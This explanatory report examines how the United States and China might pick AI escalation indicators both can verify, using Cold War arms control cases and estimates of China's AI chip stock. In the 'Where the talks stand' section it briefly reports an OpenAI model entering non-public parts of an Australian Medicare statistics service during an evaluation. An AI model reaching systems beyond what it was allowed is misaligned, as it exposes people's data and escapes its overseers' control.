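# Choosing AI escalation indicators that rival states can jointly observe and verify

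## What an escalation trigger is and how an indicator can be judged

An escalation trigger in an agreement about artificial intelligence is a measurable sign, chosen in advance, at which the parties agree to take on stricter obligations. For example, two states might accept light obligations today, such as comparing notes on safety testing, and promise to admit inspectors or cap the size of new AI projects once a chosen quantity passes a set value. "Escalation" here means only this step to stricter obligations, although writers on international security usually use the word to mean a slide towards war.

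Escalation triggers matter mainly for the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest AI models and whose governments have little trust in each other. Each government would have to believe that the indicator had appeared, even if the evidence was in the other country.

### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not yet about triggers. In May 2026, after Donald Trump's visit to China, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks on trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington,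 the two sides set up the dialogue and agreed to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

The White House fact sheet on the US-China AI incident channel did not define "incident", as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it also unclear what sort of notice each side would give the other. The two governments used different terms in their statements, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing wrote of AI. By 17 November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China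 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The next exchange was due in November, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Few results have been published. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the article does not mention the dialogue or the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that does not appear in the Chinese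 account. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne reported a separate session of the dialogue, so it remains unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

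The missing definition would have to settle cases like one from June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. The September statements can be read either way on whether a similar event would oblige Washington to alert Beijing.

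### Why agree on a trigger instead of a rule

The understanding about military decisions is a fixed rule, which applies from the first day whatever AI can do. Neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Fixed rules suit cases where the parties already know what they want to forbid, and for most of AI they do not. Negotiators who write rules early have to guess which techniques will turn out to be dangerous, and they may burden harmless work while leaving dangerous work unrestricted. Waiting will give them better evidence, but that evidence may be a disaster, and by then one side may have a lead that it will not give up.

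A trigger lets the parties negotiate duties now and put them into force only if the evidence appears. This also has a political advantage. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Stan quotes his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A government with these views might still accept a conditional duty, because it requires little until the condition is met, and a government that doubts the danger should expect that to take a long time.

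This feature is also the scheme's main weakness. A state can easily make a promise that requires nothing of it today and then break it later, and the leading state will have the most to lose by keeping its word when the trigger fires. Negotiators can also set the agreed value so high that it is never reached. And a trigger adds a dispute over measurement to the existing dispute over rules. The bargain is probably worth having only if the measurement can withstand that dispute, so the choice of indicator is very important.

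Planners in other fields have written such conditions into their plans for decades. Analysts at the American research institute RAND developed the approach for military planning in the 1990s, and Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave generalised it in 2001 as "adaptive policy". The planner starts with a policy that is good enough for now and lists the assumptions on which it rests. For each assumption that might fail, the planner picks a signpost, which is information to keep collecting, and a trigger, which is the value of the signpost at which a pre-planned change takes effect. London's flood defences work this way. The authorities monitor the sea level in the Thames estuary and can bring forward or delay the largest works, including a replacement for the Thames Barrier, depending on how fast the water rises. But those authorities own the gauge and face no opponent trying to mislead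 them. A state monitoring a rival may depend on measurements taken on the rival's territory, and the rival may want to prevent anyone from reading them correctly.

### The terms

An indicator is a quantity or event that somebody watches for evidence of how far AI has advanced. The adaptive planners would call it a signpost. A trigger is an agreed value of an indicator, or an agreed event, at which stricter obligations begin. One indicator can have several triggers, each bringing heavier duties than the last. The distinction matters because states may accept the same indicator but disagree about the value at which obligations should begin.

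Most candidate indicators measure some stage in the development or use of an AI model. A company first needs specialised chips. Its chip stock is the number it holds, adjusted for how powerful they are, and a country's chip stock is the total within its borders or under its control. The company then runs many of these chips together, often for months, to train the model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. Engineers also track the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Capability evaluations then test what the model can do under stated conditions, such as whether it can find security flaws in software or carry out a research task without help. Once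 people use the model, it may cause incidents, and its effects may show up in economic statistics.

The arms control term "national technical means" refers to a state's own remote ways of watching another state, such as satellites and signals interception. A state can use them without an invitation, so they mark a rough boundary between evidence it can gather alone and evidence its rival must hand over.

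### Three tests

Observability is how well a rival can measure an indicator without entering sites or seeing secrets. A large data centre is easy to observe because satellites can photograph its heavy power lines and cooling equipment. A test score is harder to observe because it is stored on a company's server. The military understanding from Shenzhen would also be hard to observe, since a satellite can't photograph an officer approving a strike.

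Observability comes in degrees, and a rough estimate may be less useful than it first seems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a treaty sets a trigger at 10 million chips and that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the estimate is 10 million, the true stock could be anywhere from 5 to 20 million. An estimate must be at least 20 million to prove that the rival has reached the trigger, and by then the true stock may be as high as 40 million.

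Lead time is the time between an indicator crossing its trigger and the danger it is meant to warn of. Nobody can measure it beforehand, so analysts have to infer it from trends and a guess about where the danger begins. If an indicator doubles every *d* months, and the danger begins at *k* times the trigger value, the lead time is *d* × log₂ *k* months. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the danger begins at eight times the trigger and the indicator doubles every six months. The lead time is then 18 months. If progress speeds up and the indicator doubles every three months, the lead time falls to 9 months, even though the treaty text has not changed.

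Disputability is how easily a state can contest a claim that a trigger has been reached. Vague wording makes disputes more likely, and the use of two names for one dialogue is a small example of such wording. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argued that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

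A state can see clearly what a rival is doing and still be unable to prove it. An intelligence service may know from a spy or an intercepted call exactly what a laboratory has built, but be unable to show its evidence without losing the source. The accused state can then simply deny it. Conversely, both governments may agree on the exact value of a published test score but disagree entirely about whether it means anything dangerous.

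### The time budget

These properties matter because each of them uses up or supplies time. A rough account runs as follows:

usable warning = lead time − time to detect − time to settle disputes − time to act

In a hypothetical case, an indicator crosses its trigger 9 months before the danger arrives. The rival takes 3 months to notice and confirm the crossing, the two states take 4 months to settle the accused state's objection, and the stricter obligations take another 3 months to come into force. These delays add up to 10 months, so the obligations begin a month after the danger arrives, even though none of the delays looks unreasonable on its own.

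An indicator's observability determines the time to detect, and its disputability determines the time to settle. The time to act depends mostly on the obligation. A company can suspend a training run within hours of an order, but a new inspectorate needs staff, equipment and legal powers, so states that want one would do well to build it before any trigger fires.

The parties in the example could fix the problem in several ways. If a clearer definition cut the dispute from 4 months to 1, they would have 2 months left. They could also set the trigger lower. If the indicator doubles every three months, halving the trigger value adds three months of lead time and leaves 2 months even with a 4-month dispute, but the trigger would fire in more cases where nothing dangerous follows. Third, the stricter obligations could apply provisionally during the dispute, so that the 4 months no longer use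 up lead time. But each side could then halt the other's work by making an accusation, and a state that is behind would be tempted to do so.

A two-month margin is still small if the lead time is a guess. If the true lead time is 6 months instead of 9, the repaired budgets become negative again. A prudent negotiator would want a budget to be positive even on a pessimistic estimate of lead time, which rules out many indicators that look adequate on the central estimate.

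### Tracking the danger

An indicator could do well on all three tests and still be useless if it doesn't track the danger. The power supply of a large data centre is visible, grows before the models to be trained there exist, and is hard for the owner to deny. Yet the same centre may train a dangerous model or only answer customers' questions. A trigger based on power supply would therefore produce false alarms, which stop useful work and give both sides a reason to ignore the next alarm. It could also produce missed detections, which defeat the purpose of having a trigger, if somebody built a dangerous model with less power than the negotiators expected.

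These requirements conflict. The behaviour of the finished model is the most direct evidence of danger, but it appears late, inside a company, and in a form that experts can dispute. A rival can observe physical inputs early and from outside, but these are several uncertain steps away from any harm. There is a similar conflict between precision and relevance. Whether a computation exceeded a set number of operations has a definite answer, at least in principle. The parties are more concerned with whether a model could seriously help somebody build a weapon, which no single number can determine.

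The link between an indicator and the danger can also weaken once obligations depend on the indicator. If stricter duties begin at a certain amount of training compute, a laboratory has a new reason to reach the same ability with less, so compute may stay below the threshold while the danger grows. Parties to an agreement would therefore have to check periodically whether their indicator still tracks the danger as well as it did when they chose it. If it did not, they would need a procedure for changing the trigger, and the state favoured by the old value would probably resist the change.

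## What arms control shows about indicators that rivals can watch

Long before AI, states chose quantities they could check on each other's territory. Between the world wars they counted battleships, and during the Cold War they counted missile silos and measured nuclear explosions from thousands of kilometres away. They left many other weapons unlimited, often because they could not agree on how to check them. Political scientists have explained this pattern fairly precisely.

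### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control is rare because an inspector who can see whether a military base holds forbidden weapons can also see how to attack the base. They consider fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting its rival look everywhere. If it refuses, the inspection itself must harm it in some way.

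They set this out as a bargaining game. State B can arm in secret, and state A can respond at some cost, by arming in return or by going to war. Both would save money under a deal in which B stays unarmed and A makes concessions. B will keep to the deal only if cheating does not pay, which gives this condition (in slightly simplified notation):

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the probability that A detects B's arming in a given period, λ is the probability that B's effort succeeds in that period, and k is what the effort costs. The factor δ is the weight B gives to the next period compared with this one. G is what B gains by acquiring the weapons, compared with what it gets if A catches and punishes it. S is the total saving from the deal, which is the largest reward A could offer. The left-hand side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.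 B expects a loss because A withdraws the reward if it catches B or if the new weapons appear.

Suppose, with invented figures, that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and δ is close to 1. If B has a 10% chance of success in each period, A needs at least a one-third probability of detecting cheating. If B's chance rises to 20%, that minimum rises to 87.5%. The same monitoring can therefore go from adequate to inadequate when the speed of arming doubles.

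If A can reach the required probability with its own spies and satellites, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If it cannot, B has to open up. Greater openness raises τ, but it also improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, A would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, so B will refuse to go that far. No deal is possible when the minimum openness needed to reassure A exceeds the maximum that is safe for B. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing of use to an attacker, some deal would always be available, however great the temptation to cheat.

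Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

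The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is an example of how rivals can limit what inspections reveal. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile sites, then realised that they could not accept such visits at their own plants. They later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there. Some cheating would still have been possible, but both governments now judged the risk to their secrets acceptable.

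In Coe and Vaynman's game, A can miss real arming but never detects arming that isn't there, so nobody has grounds to contest an alarm. The game is therefore very useful for judging whether rivals can observe an indicator, but almost no use for judging whether they could dispute it, which matters for triggers. Other scholars have put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off between transparency and security keeps inspections too weak to satisfy them. That is plausible for the INF Treaty, but it fits less well in cases where the two sides argued about what a measurement meant.

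### Telling civilian from military uses

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much an inspector learns by accident. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses their comparison of missiles with biological weapons. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain many commercial secrets.

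Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapons technologies and found that states can usually cope with one of two problems: military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones, or a technology so widespread that inspections would expose other military secrets. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders have to inspect it closely. But the nuclear industry is isolated from most other activity, so governments could accept inspectors without exposing the rest of their forces. Ships, by contrast, are everywhere in military and civilian life, but a battleship does not look like a freighter, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without inspections. The researchers found almost no agreements on technologies with both problems, such as drones and cyber weapons. They expect military AI to belong to this group, and suggest regulating how states use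 it instead of what they possess. Under such rules, however, a state would learn of a violation only after the harm was done.

This pessimism applies only partly to a trigger. A trigger based on a chip count would not require inspectors to work out what a system is for, as a ban on military AI would, because the count is the same whether the chips serve a bank or an air force. Integration is still a problem because, as Daley points out, one computing cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and somebody who checks its total use may learn about all of them.

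A technology can also become easier to watch. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, but in 1972 they agreed on limits in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the missiles themselves. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its military missiles and its space programme. By the end of the decade it was putting the missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and kept their well-known launch sites. Satellites improved over the same years, so it is hard to say which change mattered more. The difference matters in practice because a state can build better satellites alone, but depends on its rival to make the object easier to recognise.

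### Three inspections or seven

During the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, seismographs could detect many underground nuclear explosions from abroad but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors each year, and much of the negotiation was about how many visits to allow.

The American demand for inspections fell quickly. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) wrote that the United States had insisted on between 12 and 20 inspections a year and that its negotiator, Arthur Dean, had since mentioned 8 to 10. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed that Dean had offered 2 to 4, and he agreed to 2 or 3. Dean had held the conversations without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By April 1963 the Western demand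 was down to seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev in a joint letter that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces the letter. Khrushchev also wanted to fix the number of inspections first, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to start by settling how the inspectors would work.

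Seismology alone could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 tremors a year remain unexplained and that five of them are secret tests. Inspectors who pick sites at random have a 20% chance of finding at least one test with three visits, and a 42% chance with seven. Better seismographs would raise both chances by leaving fewer tremors unexplained. But whether a 20% risk of exposure would deter the Soviet government depended on how much it wanted to test and what it expected to happen if it got caught. Daley likewise describes each number in the real talks as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Officials in Kennedy's administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

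Khrushchev believed that inspections would enable espionage. Kennedy offered security precautions on the way to each site, but in July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three visits. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared the American assurances to a cat promising to eat only mice and not the bacon in the room. When Harriman suggested keeping somebody in the room, Khrushchev answered that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

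The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where governments were willing to rely on their own instruments. It did not ban underground tests, and American officials began preparing a series of larger ones that same month. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

An underground nuclear test gave rivals enough lead time, because a new warhead usually takes years to go from a test to the armed forces. It was only partly observable, since a rival could detect the tremor but might need to enter the country to identify its cause. It was also easy to dispute, because the accused state could blame an earthquake. An atmospheric test did well on all three criteria. Negotiators banned atmospheric tests, which their instruments could detect and identify, but left out underground tests, and weapons development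 continued through those. If negotiators choose an AI indicator mainly because it is visible, AI development could likewise continue in areas the indicator doesn't cover.

### The 150-kiloton limit

Eleven years later the superpowers tried to limit the size of underground tests. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, promising not to test any weapon with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to a delegate's memoir, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), the delegation put off choosing the limit until the leaders met, and the delegate expected a single figure of perhaps 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

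Neither side could measure the other's yields directly. Seismologists instead recorded P waves, the fastest waves from an explosion, and worked out a magnitude *m* from their size. They then converted the magnitude to a yield *Y* with a relation of this form:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The constants *a* and *b* come from explosions of known yield. The United States had published enough yields to fix the relation well for its Nevada test site, as Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*. It had no such figures for the Soviet sites, and the Nevada constants were wrong there. The hot upper mantle under Nevada absorbs much of the energy of a P wave, while the older, colder rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, absorbs less. An explosion of the same yield therefore produced a larger magnitude at Semipalatinsk.

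Because the relation is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. If the rock adds Δ to the magnitude and the analyst ignores this, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(Δ/b). With a typical *b* of about 0.8, a bias of 0.25 magnitude units roughly doubles the estimate, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons looks like an unlawful one of about 300.

American analysts did see tests of about that size in the Soviet data. In 1977 the Carter administration introduced a correction for the geology, and tests that had appeared to be around 300 kilotons were now judged to comply with the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents the correction as a way to avoid a confrontation with Moscow, and argues that the pattern of Soviet testing still pointed to violations. Also in 1977, Evernden wrote a report on regional bias for the US arms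 control agency. In their article, he and Marsh blamed the neglect of geology for inflated yield estimates and mistaken accusations of cheating. In January 1984, President Reagan reported to Congress that the evidence was ambiguous but that some Soviet tests were likely violations. His administration kept to the treaty's limit but refused to seek ratification without better verification.

Evernden and Marsh had the stronger scientific argument, since the effect of the rock is physical and seismologists can measure it. But even a correct adjustment can look politically motivated when the government making it wants a particular answer, so anyone who distrusted the Carter administration had a reason to doubt the constants it used.

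The negotiators had foreseen this difficulty. In a protocol to the treaty, the two governments promised to exchange the yields of two past explosions from each geologically distinct testing area, so that each side could calibrate its instruments. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and Washington would not ratify until it trusted its estimates of Soviet yields. It therefore could not get the data that would have improved those estimates.

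The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 broke the deadlock. Each government let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. Using a hydrodynamic method, the scientists lowered a cable into the ground close to the bomb and recorded how fast the shock wave crushed it. The Reagan administration had favoured such methods since 1983 because it expected them to give accurate yields without exposing the weapon's design. The Semipalatinsk measurement also gave seismologists an independently measured yield to check their constants for the Soviet site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments' success with bringing about ratification in December 1990. Under the final terms, the parties exchanged data and could use both seismic and hydrodynamic measurements, with seismic monitoring for every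 test planned to exceed 50 kilotons.

Yield was observable, because instruments abroad could record every large test. Lead time was also adequate, since a few oversized tests would have done little to change the military balance in a year or two. But yield was open to dispute, because scientists had to convert the quantity they measured into the quantity the leaders had limited. Many AI indicators need a similar conversion, for example from a building's power supply to the number of chips inside. It would help the parties to calibrate the conversion together before they sign, because after the first accusation each will want a particular answer. The superpowers could tolerate a wait of 16 years between signature and ratification, but with a lead time of nine months, as in the earlier example, a dispute of even one year would make the trigger useless.

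### Weapons defined by what satellites could see

In the second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II), negotiators tried to prevent such arguments by basing their definitions on what the other side could observe. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979. The two governments agreed to rely on national technical means, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. But a satellite cannot count the warheads inside a missile, and one missile could carry several.

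The negotiators therefore agreed to count by type. Once a state had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. They treated launchers similarly. At two Soviet bases, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, launchers for single-warhead missiles looked much like those for multiple-warhead missiles, and Moscow agreed to count all of them in the more tightly limited category. It accepted an overcount in return for not having to let anyone look inside.

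For aircraft, the treaty's drafters used the phrase "functionally related observable differences" to mean visible features that show whether an aircraft can do the work of a heavy bomber, or of a bomber that carries long-range cruise missiles. The Soviet Union promised to give such features to 31 tanker aircraft built on a bomber design. The United States went further with the B-52s that carried cruise missiles. It added curved fairings where the wings met the body so that Soviet satellites could pick these aircraft out, even though the fairings did nothing to help them carry the missiles.

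Some limits still depended on things that were harder to see. The treaty permitted each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from an older one by more than 5% in properties such as length, diameter and throw-weight (the useful load it could carry). The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new type, the SS-25, but Moscow said it was a modernised version of the SS-13. Analysts had to infer throw-weight from a missile's flight, and Soviet engineers encrypted much of the data their missiles sent back during tests.

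Launchers did fairly well on all three tests. Satellites could see them, workers needed many months to build a silo, and the counting rules left little room for argument. The 5% rule was much easier to dispute. Launchers were also an imperfect measure of the danger, because a state could keep spare missiles elsewhere. Clear definitions were not enough to make the treaty last. The Senate never approved it. Both governments said they would respect its main limits, but in November 1986 the United States openly exceeded one of them by equipping another B-52 with cruise missiles, a step it had announced.

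Counting by type could be useful for AI because inspectors would not have to find out what a data centre's chips were doing. Parties could agree, for example, to treat every data centre above a certain size as if it were running the largest training run it could support. This would overstate the amount of training, perhaps by a lot, and companies that use their data centres only to answer customers' questions would object.

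### Daley's three warnings

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, expects these difficulties to reinforce each other in AI. He imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Checking compliance might require information about chip inventories, network traffic and how heavily a company uses its machines. He first warns that this information would also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie.

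He then warns that better monitoring can also make spying more effective. Even if a government agreed to release only a series of summary reports, a rival could use them to infer how often a laboratory runs experiments, or combine them with satellite pictures and job advertisements to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store the reports and analyse them years later with stronger AI. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lets the monitoring state learn more about compliance from the same access, but it also reduces how much access the other state can safely give.

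Daley's third warning, taken from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that politicians decide how much verification is adequate. In the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. Muffling was possible, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. Daley thinks the three problems would form a loop in AI. Fear of espionage leads a government to restrict access, the restriction leaves doubt, domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more access, and the demand increases the fear.

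The loop is plausible, but Daley does not show that it is inevitable. The INF sensor is evidence that better technology can have the opposite effect, because it reduced what inspectors learned by accident and made an agreement easier. Daley's own remedy, which he calls filterability, also aims to limit what inspectors learn by accident. A monitoring system would separate the finding on whether a state is complying from all other information, and the inspected state could check what information had left the building. Daley says it is conjecture whether this can work for large AI systems against a determined government.

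### Baker's more hopeful reading

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three groups of agreements: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system that states put into wide use has had no known major failure, though weaker earlier systems did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb using secret sites, which led governments to strengthen the inspections considerably.

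Baker concludes that AI verification could become about as difficult as nuclear verification was, if states prepare. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways of checking what AI chips have done without exposing private data. States would also need to start with a limited system whose powers they could extend quickly. The superpowers did something similar when they inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. They also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so Baker doubts that secrecy about the location of data centres would make verification impossible. He gives an example of a possible rule that is very close to a trigger, in which developers would stop training a large model if its ability to carry out cyber attacks reached a certain level on an objective benchmark.

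The nuclear record is probably less reassuring than it looks. It would not include undiscovered violations, and Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems. His conclusion also covers only large-scale training on specialised chips. Within that scope, he and Daley both want monitoring that protects secrets, but they disagree about whether the protection would last. Baker treats it as an engineering task that could reduce the fear of espionage to a level states have accepted before, while Daley expects improving AI to find new secrets in the same data.

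Researchers could partly settle this by experiment. Daley recommends that American and Chinese specialists test candidate systems and measure how much they leak before their governments adopt fixed positions. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, did comparable work on seismic monitoring for two decades, and negotiators later used its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

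### Where the analogy with AI breaks

By the 1970s each superpower could destroy the other, and a modest lead in missiles did not change that. The leading state in AI may believe that a modest lead will become permanent. Daley accepts that such a state would have little reason to give its rival any warning, and he limits his argument to cases where neither side expects a lasting monopoly. Neither he nor Baker shows that this condition holds for the United States and China.

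A trigger also differs from a limit in that crossing it breaks no promise. A state that tested a 300-kiloton bomb would have broken its promise, so it had strong reason to deny the test. A state whose AI crosses a trigger may be readier to admit it if both sides then take on the same new duties. But a rival that is behind may still be tempted to exaggerate what it has seen.

A calibration of computation against AI ability would also soon go out of date, whereas the scientists' calibration of their instruments at Semipalatinsk remained useful because a kiloton meant the same in 1990 as in 1974. Researchers keep finding more efficient training methods, and Daley points out that some models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run.

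AI differs most from the three Cold War cases in lead time. In all three, armed forces needed years to take the dangerous step, whether turning a test into a deployed warhead or building enough silos to change the balance, and their governments could argue in the meantime. A company can copy a finished model in hours. Daley observes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. He therefore wants monitoring during training and a fast procedure for challenges. Cold War negotiators spent most of their effort on observability and disputability because they had time, and an AI indicator that matched theirs on both could still give its signal too late.

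## Chip stocks and data centres counted from outside

A company can copy a finished model in hours, but the chips that trained it are physical goods that someone has to make, buy, ship, and install in a building with enough power and cooling. An outsider can look for evidence at each step, which makes a country's chip stock a natural first candidate for an indicator.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking on a rival by the access they need. Five need no permission: satellite and other remote images, whistleblowers, monitoring of energy use, customs data and financial intelligence. Three need the rival to admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two, location tracking and automatic reporting, depend on features inside the chips, so manufacturers have to cooperate too. Wasil and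 colleagues wrote about verifying bans and limits, but a trigger needs much the same evidence. They expect the methods that need no permission to reveal large computing sites and unusual imports, but to work less well against a state that is trying to hide something. Recent attempts to count China's chips support that judgement, and the counts have large errors.

### Adding up China's chips

The easiest chips to count are those that companies sold openly. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of data from a nonprofit research institute, includes estimates of sales that its staff derive from financial reports and other company disclosures. The analyst Aqib Zakaria used Epoch's data in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, including chips abroad that they rent over the internet. He converts each type of chip to H100-equivalents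 (H100e) by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's estimates are:

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.345 million | 7.0 |
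| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1.026 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

The estimates are less reliable where companies disclose less. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD report their sales to shareholders, so the range for legal purchases is narrow. Chinese chip makers publish less, and outsiders don't know how close their chips come to the advertised speeds. Outsiders can still set an upper limit on Chinese production by tracking a scarce component, such as the high-bandwidth memory needed by Huawei, the largest Chinese maker. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

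A second analyst, Nick Corvino, separately estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its known models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, but it may be partly luck because the ranges are so wide. ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within an order of magnitude, which is a much weaker claim than its 90% range.

### Estimating what smugglers carried

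The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought some in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most thorough public attempt to estimate how many. It makes two estimates, one from chips leaving the legal supply chain and one from chips on sale inside China.

The diversion estimate begins with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that. In the larger, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China, so Epoch assumes that between half and all of the servers did. The other case concerns chips that seem to be missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

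Epoch then discounts the allegations for errors and for chips that never arrived, and divides the result by the share of smuggling that comes to light. Nobody knows this share. Epoch's central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a note in the same study puts the top at 60%). For the same number of known chips, a share of 10% gives a total eight times as large as a share of 80%. Epoch estimates that 530,000 H100e were diverted, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

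The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells a year. Journalists found between 70 and 100 distributors in 2024, and Epoch allows for 38 to 150. Epoch assumes a typical seller handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers. This gives an estimate of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

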